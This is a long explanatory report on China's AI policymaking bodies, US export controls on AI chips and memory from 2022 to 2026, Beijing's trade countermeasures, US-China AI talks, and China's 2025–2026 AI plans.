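# China's government and frontier AI: its concerns about US models, its aims in talks with Washington, and the effect of chip controls

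## Who makes AI policy in China, and how chip controls work

China and the United States build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Chinese government has had a national plan for AI since 2017. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the chips that developers need to build and run such models, because it says the chips help the Chinese military. Beijing objects that Washington defines national security too broadly, and it has pushed Chinese firms towards self-reliance, which means making key technologies at home so that no foreign government can cut them off. In May 2026 President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing, and the two governments announced an official dialogue on AI.

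### The Party and the ministries

The Chinese Communist Party ranks above China's government. Xi leads the Party, along with the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders, and its much smaller Standing Committee. They steer the ministries through Party commissions, each covering a field such as the internet, science or foreign affairs, and through Party committees inside the ministries. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide written after the May 2026 summit, Sheehan places the real political power in these Party bodies, though he finds that the top ones give direction and approval and seldom deal with regulatory detail. He also warns that outsiders can see very little of the turf wars, and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

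The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the major AI development plans, which are the 2017 plan and the 2025 "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. Government bodies one level below it issue the binding rules. China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a set of rules that has grown one technology at a time.

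Most of those measures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and it runs the system under which companies register their models and test them before release. For years the tests dealt mainly with what officials call "content security", or keeping AI output within the existing limits on online speech. According to Sheehan, over roughly the last two years CAC and its subordinate bodies have also taken on psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop. CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, so few layers separate it from the top leadership.

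The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planner, had only a limited role in AI policy until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and showed the leadership how far China trailed. The leaders then apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though nobody announced this, and Sheehan cannot say how the coordination works or how well. Outsiders can see that the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023 and that it leads the implementation of AI+. It also has a large say over computing infrastructure.

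The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles AI in industry, and its institutes do much of the technical work behind CAC's rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology was the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank. Since a reorganisation in 2023, that ministry has served as the office of a Party science commission and advises on long-range strategy, including ways past foreign "chokepoints". Ministries often issue policy together. For instance, MIIT led a plan for AI in manufacturing, and *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, the translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists CAC and the NDRC among the plan's co-authors. A plan with that many co-authors is probably a compromise, so it is risky to attribute it to any one agency.

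The remaining bodies matter mostly where AI involves foreign governments. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) conducts AI diplomacy, and the head of its arms control department holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, helps test software for weaknesses that an attacker could use. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs China's own export controls, which forbid sending listed goods abroad without a government licence. In April 2025 it barred exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 US entities. It later suspended the ban. In November, Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that the suspension would run for two more months and that exporters would still have to apply to the ministry for licences.

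### Whose words count

With so many bodies involved, "China says" can refer to a statement from almost any of them. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, offered the rule that an official comment's authority depends on the issuer's place in the hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) draws on her work and that of Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment to create a rough scale of authority.

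Speeches by top leaders rank highest. A State Council plan comes close behind under Miller's rule, because it commits the whole cabinet. Politburo study sessions, in which an outside expert leads a discussion, are a softer signal at this level. CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats the choice of topic as an important sign of what the leaders care about.

A ministry spokesperson's official statement is also authoritative, but usually narrower. It puts on record the position the ministry wants to hold on one matter, often in reply to a journalist's question. An editorial in the *People's Daily* gives the view of the Party's Central Committee, which sponsors the paper. Commentaries under pen names are harder to rank. "Zhong Sheng", a name that sounds like "voice of China", appears to belong to the paper's international staff. Swaine first called such pieces quasi-authoritative, but later decided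 that they were at best the upper end of the non-authoritative kind. Articles by individual scholars have less authority still. A serving minister's signed article has much more authority than a scholar's because of the author's rank, but less than a plan, which is issued in the cabinet's name rather than one official's.

Foreign journalists have often quoted the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid under the *People's Daily*, as if it stated China's official position. Miller held that nothing in it is authoritative, because it is a commercial paper and does not represent its parent. But it publishes reactions quickly, while official ones can take a couple of days. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss reads such early commentary as a sign of domestic pressure that the government has chosen to allow.

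An anonymous official quoted in a foreign newspaper falls outside this scale, because readers cannot judge the speaker's rank and no institution answers for the words. The remarks may still be true, and may be franker than anything on the record, since a formal statement shows what Beijing will stand behind in public rather than what its officials believe. Unnamed sources are often the only evidence of what the leadership privately fears or offers. Their accounts are reports about Chinese policy, and are weaker evidence of it than an official statement.

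Official English translations from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs can also mislead. Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, found that they vary in quality, are often edited paraphrases, and sometimes carry a different message from the Chinese.

### "Equal emphasis on development and security"

Chinese officials repeatedly say that China gives equal emphasis to development and security in AI. A MOFCOM spokesperson said this on 20 October 2026 when responding to a US order that civilian federal agencies stop using Chinese AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

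"Development" means economic growth and technical progress, which for AI includes both building the technology and getting it into use. "Security" translates *anquan*, which covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. In Party doctrine it also covers the Party's hold on power. A *People's Daily* series translated by CSIS ties political security to the life and death of the Party and the country. A Chinese official who speaks of AI security may therefore mean a forbidden essay, a cyberattack or a model that escapes human control, and the meaning is clear only from context.

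The formula gives no rule for cases in which the two aims conflict, and the balance between them has shifted even though the wording has not changed. Between 2020 and 2022 the authorities cracked down on technology companies. ChatGPT then prompted the leadership to reconsider how much control to impose. In 2023 it set up a National Data Administration under the NDRC to promote the economic use of data, and took some power over data away from CAC, which had focused on restricting it. Newer policy still pairs the two aims. When CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions in May 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, the consultancy Trivium China saw a "familiar dual-track playbook" of faster development and stronger security. The powers and money each agency receives are probably a better guide to the balance than the formula.

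### Why AI needs so many chips

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training is the process of finding good values for the weights. The computer predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the actual text, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. When the finished model is run, the computer uses the weights to produce each piece of an answer without changing them. Both training and running a model require computing power, known as compute. Training takes a vast amount but eventually ends, while running the model takes far less per answer but continues for as long as people use it.

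The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (numbers stored as 16 binary digits). Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calculates this from the chip's 528 units, which each perform 1,024 operations per clock tick, at 1.83 billion ticks a second. Running constantly at that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and 30,000 of them would need 39 days. A US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, would have controlled the export of some models trained with more operations than that.

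In practice, the chips in a cluster are often idle. They have to exchange results constantly, so slow links keep them waiting, and a cluster with a poor network does much less computing than its chips could in total.

Memory speed also limits how fast a chip can run a model. To produce each fragment of text, the chip must read the model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips right beside the processor, shortens this delay. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, the H100 and its successor, the H200, contain the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. But the H100 has five stacks of HBM and the H200 has six of a more advanced type, which makes the H200 better at running models.

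### How the US controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS cited China's use of advanced computers in military planning and in the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and denied that it was protecting US industry from competition.

An exporter first checks whether an item is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. This covers everything inside the United States and every US-made item anywhere. As BIS's *Part 734* explains, that status does not by itself mean the exporter needs a licence. The exporter next checks the item against a control list, and then checks the destination. Powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090 on the list and need a licence to go to China. BIS judges applications under a published review policy.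 Under a "presumption of denial", it will refuse unless the applicant shows something exceptional, while "case by case" review leaves the result open. Washington can therefore loosen or tighten restrictions by changing the review policy without altering the list, as it did for certain chips in January 2026.

What puts a chip on the list is mainly its total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS adopted in October 2023. Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026) sets out the formula in the regulation:

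TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step is one multiplication and one addition. Lockwood's figure for the H100 already counts these separately, so multiplying it by the bit length gives 989 × 16 = 15,824, or roughly 15,800. This is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps the comparison fair, because a chip can typically do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

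A smaller chip is also restricted if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. BIS added this test to stop buyers from wiring many small chips together to match one restricted chip. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, so a thousand H100s have about 15.8 million TPP. TPP does not measure memory, so the H100 and H200, which share a logic die, score about the same even though the H200 runs models better. BIS has controlled HBM separately since December 2024.

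The Entity List restricts exports to particular customers. BIS lists people and organisations that it reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Sellers then need a licence to supply them with the items specified in each entry. In many cases that means everything subject to the EAR, including goods that other buyers in China can get freely. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), updated in November 2025, describes a presumption of denial as the most common policy for reviewing licence applications. A listing covers only items under US jurisdiction, so it does not ban all business with the company. It also does not automatically cover the company's subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the limits to firms at least half owned by listed entities, then suspended it. BIS's *Extension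 of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, matching the two months that MOFCOM gave the 16 US entities.

Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that US firms design, so neither tool would achieve much if it covered only American goods. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to some goods made abroad. Under the version for AI chips, a foreign-made chip must meet two tests, one for the product and one for the destination. To meet the product test, the chip must be of the controlled kind, and either the chip itself or an essential piece of equipment in the plant that made it must be the direct product of certain US technology or software. Since January 2025, any destination in the world meets the second test, as long as the seller knows where the chip is going. If the Taiwanese manufacturer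 TSMC uses US design software to make a chip above the threshold for a Chinese customer, the chip is subject to the EAR even if it never enters the United States, and whether it needs a licence is decided as it would be for a chip from California.

Other versions of the rule are based on the customer instead of the destination. They apply to companies that carry a special footnote on the Entity List, and they cover a much wider range of foreign goods than AI chips. The reach of all these rules depends on how much of the world's chip industry uses American tools, so they would have little reach over a Chinese supply chain that used none.

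Each of these tools applies when someone ships or transfers an item. A company that rents time on chips in a data centre elsewhere receives no such item, and BIS did not generally treat this remote access as an export of the chips. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to treat rented chips more like shipped ones. The same rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

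## 2017 to January 2025: the first AI plan, the first chip controls and the first talks

### Targets for 2030

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the English version by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, it set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030:

| Year | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
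|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

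A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. The core-industry figures imply growth of about a fifth a year from 2020 to 2030, by which time China was to be the "world's primary AI innovation center".

The State Council called AI a new engine of growth and a new focus of international competition, and wanted it used in factories, hospitals, farms and the armed forces. It also expected AI to help officials maintain social stability, partly by detecting changes in the public mood early. It listed lost jobs, violations of privacy and trouble in international relations among the risks, and asked that development stay "safe, reliable, and controllable", so Beijing has paired AI development with security since at least 2017.

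Much of the plan is aspirational. Companies were to choose their own technical routes while the government planned, supported and regulated. The State Council also favoured open-source sharing and wanted to draw on research resources around the world, so it does not seem to have been planning to do without foreign technology. It acknowledged that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips.

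It also asked military and civilian researchers to share their results and resources. US officials later cited this policy, known as military-civil fusion, and the 2030 goal when they restricted chip sales.

### October 2022: the first chip rule

In late August 2022 US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its strongest data-centre chips, the A100 and the new H100. BIS followed with a general rule on 7 October. Its earlier controls had mostly depended on who the buyer was or whether the seller knew of a military use. BIS argued that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which goods would reach the military. It therefore required a licence for exports to the whole country and said it would presume denial for most applications.

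The rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that later became TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800 (300 × 16). BIS presumably included transfer speed because large training runs need many chips working together.

BIS also restricted supercomputers, defined as systems able to perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). It extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. To try to stop China from making equivalent chips itself, BIS required suppliers to get a licence before equipping Chinese factories that made advanced chips, including processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer. Americans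 needed a licence to help such factories even when the goods involved were outside US jurisdiction.

Within weeks, Nvidia found a way to keep selling to China. Its A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which computed as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it made a Chinese version of the H100, the H800, by cutting the links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 scored as high as the H100, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. Slow links hamper training, but engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its efficient methods, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

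Chinese companies also bought chips in anticipation of the next rule. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for chips due in 2024.

### October 2023: closing the gap in the first rule

On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition. BIS wrote that it had learned that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of link speed, so both the A800 and the H800 were now controlled. The same rule introduced the density test for smaller chips.

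BIS created a second tier for data-centre chips below the main threshold. It covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6 TPP per square millimetre, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers had to notify BIS before exporting these chips to China. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the government then had 25 days to decide whether a sale could go ahead or needed a licence.

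BIS was also trying to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. It had seen reports that some bought them through foreign subsidiaries, so it required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was. It extended licensing to more third countries for the same reason. The reports also described Chinese companies using controlled chips in data centres abroad. BIS asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible rules for this, but it did not restrict chip rental, so Chinese developers could keep renting chips abroad.

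The new rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but on 23 October US officials told Nvidia that the limits on its data-centre chips applied immediately. This left Chinese buyers almost no time for last-minute purchases. BIS had argued against long delays in the rule, writing that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key factory equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts.

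Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and the other affected destinations had been generating 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. It soon designed another chip for China, the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Dividing this by the die area of about 814 square millimetres gives 2.9 TPP per square millimetre, below 3.2. The H20 therefore fell outside both tiers. It also kept a large amount of fast memory, which neither test measured.

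BIS's published replies to 43 public comments on the 2022 rule cover some of the main arguments over whether the controls could work. One commenter said that China's military relied mainly on older chips made in China, and that the country could probably develop better ones if it needed them, though slowly and at great cost. BIS accepted that some weapons might not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design nuclear weapons did.

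Another commenter said that the rule had significantly helped China's own materials suppliers. BIS acknowledged that Chinese companies might try to fill gaps in the market, but said it had chosen "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make. That defence weakens as Chinese factories learn to make those items, so it best supports using the controls to delay China.

Commenters also disputed the purpose of the controls. One cited Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, who had said the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead and should keep "as large a lead as possible". BIS replied that its controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described. Chinese officials could reasonably read this reply to mean that the United States intended to hold back computing across China, even though BIS's stated concerns were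 military power and human rights.

### December 2024: memory and factory tools

Chinese companies that designed their own AI chips could still buy HBM abroad, but they knew this might end. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and some start-ups had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since the start of the year, and that China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half.

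BIS restricted HBM on 2 December 2024. The control covered stacks that can deliver more than 2 gigabytes of data a second for each square millimetre of their area, according to the trade-control journal WorldECR (2024). Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold. The control also applied to foreign-made HBM if it used the specified US technology, so it reached the South Korean manufacturers as well as the American one, Micron. Sellers had until 31 December to comply.

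The same package aimed to limit China's ability to make chips. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tool, and 140 additions to the Entity List, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over specified foreign-made equipment bound for China if it contained even one American chip.

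BIS was responding to China's efforts to get around the earlier equipment limits. It wrote in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that Beijing was supporting chip research, building alternative supply sites and funding Chinese makers of chipmaking tools.

The Commerce Department said the package was meant to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair its development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The department's reasons were still military, but an indigenous chip industry also supplies phones, cars and hospitals, so the second aim came close to Beijing's long-standing accusation that Washington was obstructing China's development.

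### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. China already faced a near-total ban on powerful chips, so the rule mainly added control over the places where Chinese companies might get chips or computing power indirectly.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts 18 allies exempt from the rule's chip caps and about 120 countries subject to them. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could get no chips under the rule. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) puts the cap at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country for 2025 to 2027. That is roughly 50,000 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. A government that committed to protecting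 the chips in line with US security interests could have up to twice as many.

Data-centre owners could apply for approved status, which gave them allowances outside the national cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the conditions, which included checks on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity. BIS also controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Without this control, a Chinese company might have obtained a trained model without needing the chips used to train it.

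Nvidia publicly attacked the rule the day it came out. Neither the company nor its customers had to adapt much, because most of the requirements were not due to start until 15 May 2025. By then the Trump administration had decided to rescind the rule, and BIS had told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said it would formally repeal the rule in a later notice.

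### Beijing's countermeasures

China filed a complaint against the October 2022 rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December of that year. MOFCOM accused Washington of stretching national security to cover protectionism. The US government replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. A WTO complaint begins with consultations, and if these fail, the complainant can ask for a panel to rule. China had not asked for one by the end of 2024. Even a victory might have achieved little beyond formally recording China's position, because the US could have blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which had lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019.

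In May 2023, after a cybersecurity review, CAC told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory-chip maker. On 3 July MOFCOM and the customs authority announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Manufacturers use gallium in radar, power electronics and LEDs, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium, by the US Geological Survey's estimate, and well over half of the world's germanium.

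Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, though some shipments resumed once MOFCOM began to grant licences. The Chinese government said the licences protected national security and targeted no particular country, the same kind of justification Washington had given for its chip rules. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned BIS that China might retaliate with its own trade limits. BIS replied in October 2023, when the metal licences were already in force, that such concerns could not deter it from protecting national security.

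MOFCOM announced export licence requirements for some kinds of graphite on 20 October 2023, three days after the second US chip rule, and for antimony in August 2024. The sharpest response came on 3 December 2024, the day after the HBM rule. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes a ban in principle on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. China also planned stricter reviews of graphite exports and banned exports of dual-use items for US military purposes.

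This time MOFCOM named the United States. It also warned that people in other countries who passed the Chinese goods on to American buyers would be liable under Chinese law. Washington claims similar authority over goods that foreign companies send to China. Within a week, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. By then, four Chinese industry associations had told their members that American chips were no longer safe to rely on.

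Apart from the action against Micron and the Nvidia investigation, these measures put little direct pressure on companies that design AI chips, because the chips are mostly silicon. The minerals matter more to makers of military electronics, telecoms equipment and batteries. Beijing was probably showing that it could retaliate, and perhaps creating something to trade away in later talks.

It put much more money into making chips at home. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is a state vehicle that buys stakes in chip companies:

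| Phase | Set up | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | About 139 billion yuan |
| II | 2019 | About 204 billion yuan |
| III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) |

The fund's third phase was slightly larger than the first two combined. The fund began eight years before the October 2022 rule, so China was already pursuing self-reliance in chips. US controls made that policy more urgent and gave Chinese buyers a commercial reason to choose domestic suppliers they might otherwise have avoided. The fund's size does not show what it achieved, and in 2022 Chinese anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several people who had managed its money.

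### The Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October 2023, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's scheme of overseas infrastructure lending and construction. BIS had issued its second chip rule only the day before, too late for the initiative's text to have been a reply to it, but the text was clearly written with the earlier controls in mind.

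The initiative, a short list of principles, proposed that all countries should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or political system. It called for governments to test AI systems and regulate them according to risk, and for developers to keep AI under human control. China also called for caution over military uses, more say for developing countries, and discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI. It wanted governments and companies to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying AI there, and not to use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's affairs.

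The passage on access contained China's objection to US policy. The government opposed forming exclusive groups or drawing ideological lines in ways that would stop other countries from developing AI. It also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that created barriers and disrupted the AI supply chain. The text did not name the United States, but no other government was restricting AI chips on the same scale.

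Beijing made the chip controls an AI governance issue by including this complaint in a governance document. In its view, a government that denies other countries computing power cannot claim to be building fair global rules for AI. US officials saw the controls as a separate security matter that agreement on AI risks would not change. The initiative did not resolve the problem that a chip sold for civilian AI can also serve a military. It also set no technical limits and included no way to check whether countries were following its principles.

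Two weeks later, China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or unintended loss of control.

### One meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

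Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who headed the MFA's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the Party's central foreign affairs office, the science ministry, the NDRC, CAC and MIIT. China sent people from most of the bodies that make its AI policy, but it chose a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States to lead them. Beijing may have seen the meeting more as part of that relationship than as a technical exchange.

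US officials told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over technology controls and were not offering to cooperate on research. They wanted to compare views of the risks and keep a channel open. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive in its readout. It said the two sides exchanged views on AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The US government described continued communication as a way to manage competition responsibly.

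According to the Chinese readout, the two sides also discussed AI's risks and each country's domestic rules, and it too described AI as a source of both opportunity and danger. But the Chinese delegation asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance, and said it was willing to work with others, including the United States, towards widely accepted standards. The delegation also took what the Chinese government called a stern position on US "restrictions and suppression" in AI. Each government's readout omitted the other's complaint, which in the American case was about misuse.

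Neither government reported an agreement or a date for a second round, and none took place before Biden left office in January 2025. The United States then issued two more chip rules, so the protest had no visible effect on policy. The two governments did support each other at the United Nations. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding or addresses the chip controls.

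### Human control of nuclear weapons

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific commitment of the period, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. The two leaders also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

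Washington had wanted this commitment from China for some time. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China had not previously stated the principle jointly with its main rival. Doing so required little concession from either side, since neither had expressed any wish to let a machine order a nuclear strike.

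The harder cases arise earlier in the process, when officers might use AI to interpret radar and satellite data, judge whether an attack is under way or recommend a response. A human who makes the final decision based on a mistaken warning is still formally in control. The three Western governments had promised human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision, but the Lima wording covered only the decision itself. It set no technical standard and gave neither country a way to inspect the other's systems. The two governments also had no formal arms control talks in which to work out the details, because China had suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

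## 2025 to mid-2026: what official Chinese documents say AI is for and what could go wrong

China's leaders began updating their 2017 AI priorities in 2025, while US controls barred Chinese companies from buying the most powerful American chips. The Politburo discussed AI in April 2025, the State Council issued its "AI+" plan in August, and the national legislature approved a new Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Each time, officials called for wide use of AI in the economy, Chinese-made chips and software, and frontier research, but they were much more precise about some of these aims than others.

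### The Politburo session of April 2025

The Politburo's study session of 25 April 2025 was only its second on AI, after one in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured, and then Xi spoke. Outsiders know the speech only from a summary by Xinhua, the state news agency, titled *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Its headline called for self-reliance, a strong focus on applications, and orderly development.

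Xi said that China had to face its gaps directly. To "win superiority" in AI, he said, it needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and had to master high-end chips and foundational software (the operating systems, programming tools and other code on which applications run). He wanted the chips and software to work together as a system under China's own control. Software matters because most AI developers have written their code for Nvidia's tools, so even a fast Chinese chip is of limited use until good tools exist for it.

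Xi listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete range of industries, many possible uses for AI and a huge market. These help more with using AI than with training the largest models, for which China's scarcest input is compute. He told officials to support AI through tax, government purchasing and intellectual property policy, and to have it taught at every stage of education.

He also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for new laws and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xinhua reported no figures or deadlines for these measures.

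### Adoption targets in the AI+ plan

The figures came four months later. The State Council completed the AI+ plan on 21 August 2025 and published it on 26 August. The English translation of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) gives these goals:

| Year | Adoption of new smart devices and AI agents | Wider goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70% | Broad and deep use of AI in six fields |
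| 2030 | Over 90% | AI as a major source of economic growth |
| 2035 | No figure | A fully developed "intelligent economy and smart society" |

The six fields are science, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, government and global cooperation. The State Council wanted AI to help breed crops, teach pupils, diagnose patients, keep old people company and process official paperwork. It also wanted AI to help maintain public security and police the internet. It expected some people to lose work, and told officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs.

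The percentages are hard to interpret because the State Council did not say whether they refer to people, companies or devices, and gave no starting figure. Its examples of smart devices include AI-equipped phones, computers and cars, so people replacing old phones could account for much of the progress. A high adoption rate would not show that AI had made anyone more productive.

The plan also sets out eight supporting tasks, which cover models, data, compute, the environment for applications, open-source software, talent, regulation and security. Under compute, the State Council promised support for AI chips and the software they need, and faster progress on very large computing clusters. Under models, it supported several technical routes at once and more efficient ways to train and run models. It gave no figures for any of these tasks.

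The State Council told local governments to adapt the plan to their own conditions. Ministries then wrote plans for particular sectors. In the manufacturing plan, which CSET translated, they said they would select 1,000 companies as benchmarks for others to copy.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. It covers the whole economy from 2026 to 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes it as the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

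The strongest language concerns technologies that foreign governments can withhold. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, as translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, says the government will adopt "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. For chips, the government plans to refine older manufacturing processes, improve advanced ones, and develop processors, memory and chipmaking equipment, three areas in which BIS had restricted sales to China. Beijing later limited purchases of Nvidia chips too, so self-reliance has affected what companies buy as well as what the state funds.

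MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China pledged "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI and quantum technology. In EUCLERA's translation, the passage on extraordinary measures names chips and basic software but not AI. AI comes first in the next passage, on strategic frontier technologies, where the wording is more routine. There, the government promises to develop AI chips and their software, explore new model designs, and study interpretability, or working out how a model arrives at its outputs.

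The planners wanted national monitoring and scheduling of computing power, more leasing of it, and lower costs for small companies. They asked only for feasibility studies on ultra-large clusters. They also proposed exploring computing infrastructure outside mainland China, which became more significant once Washington moved to restrict rented chips.

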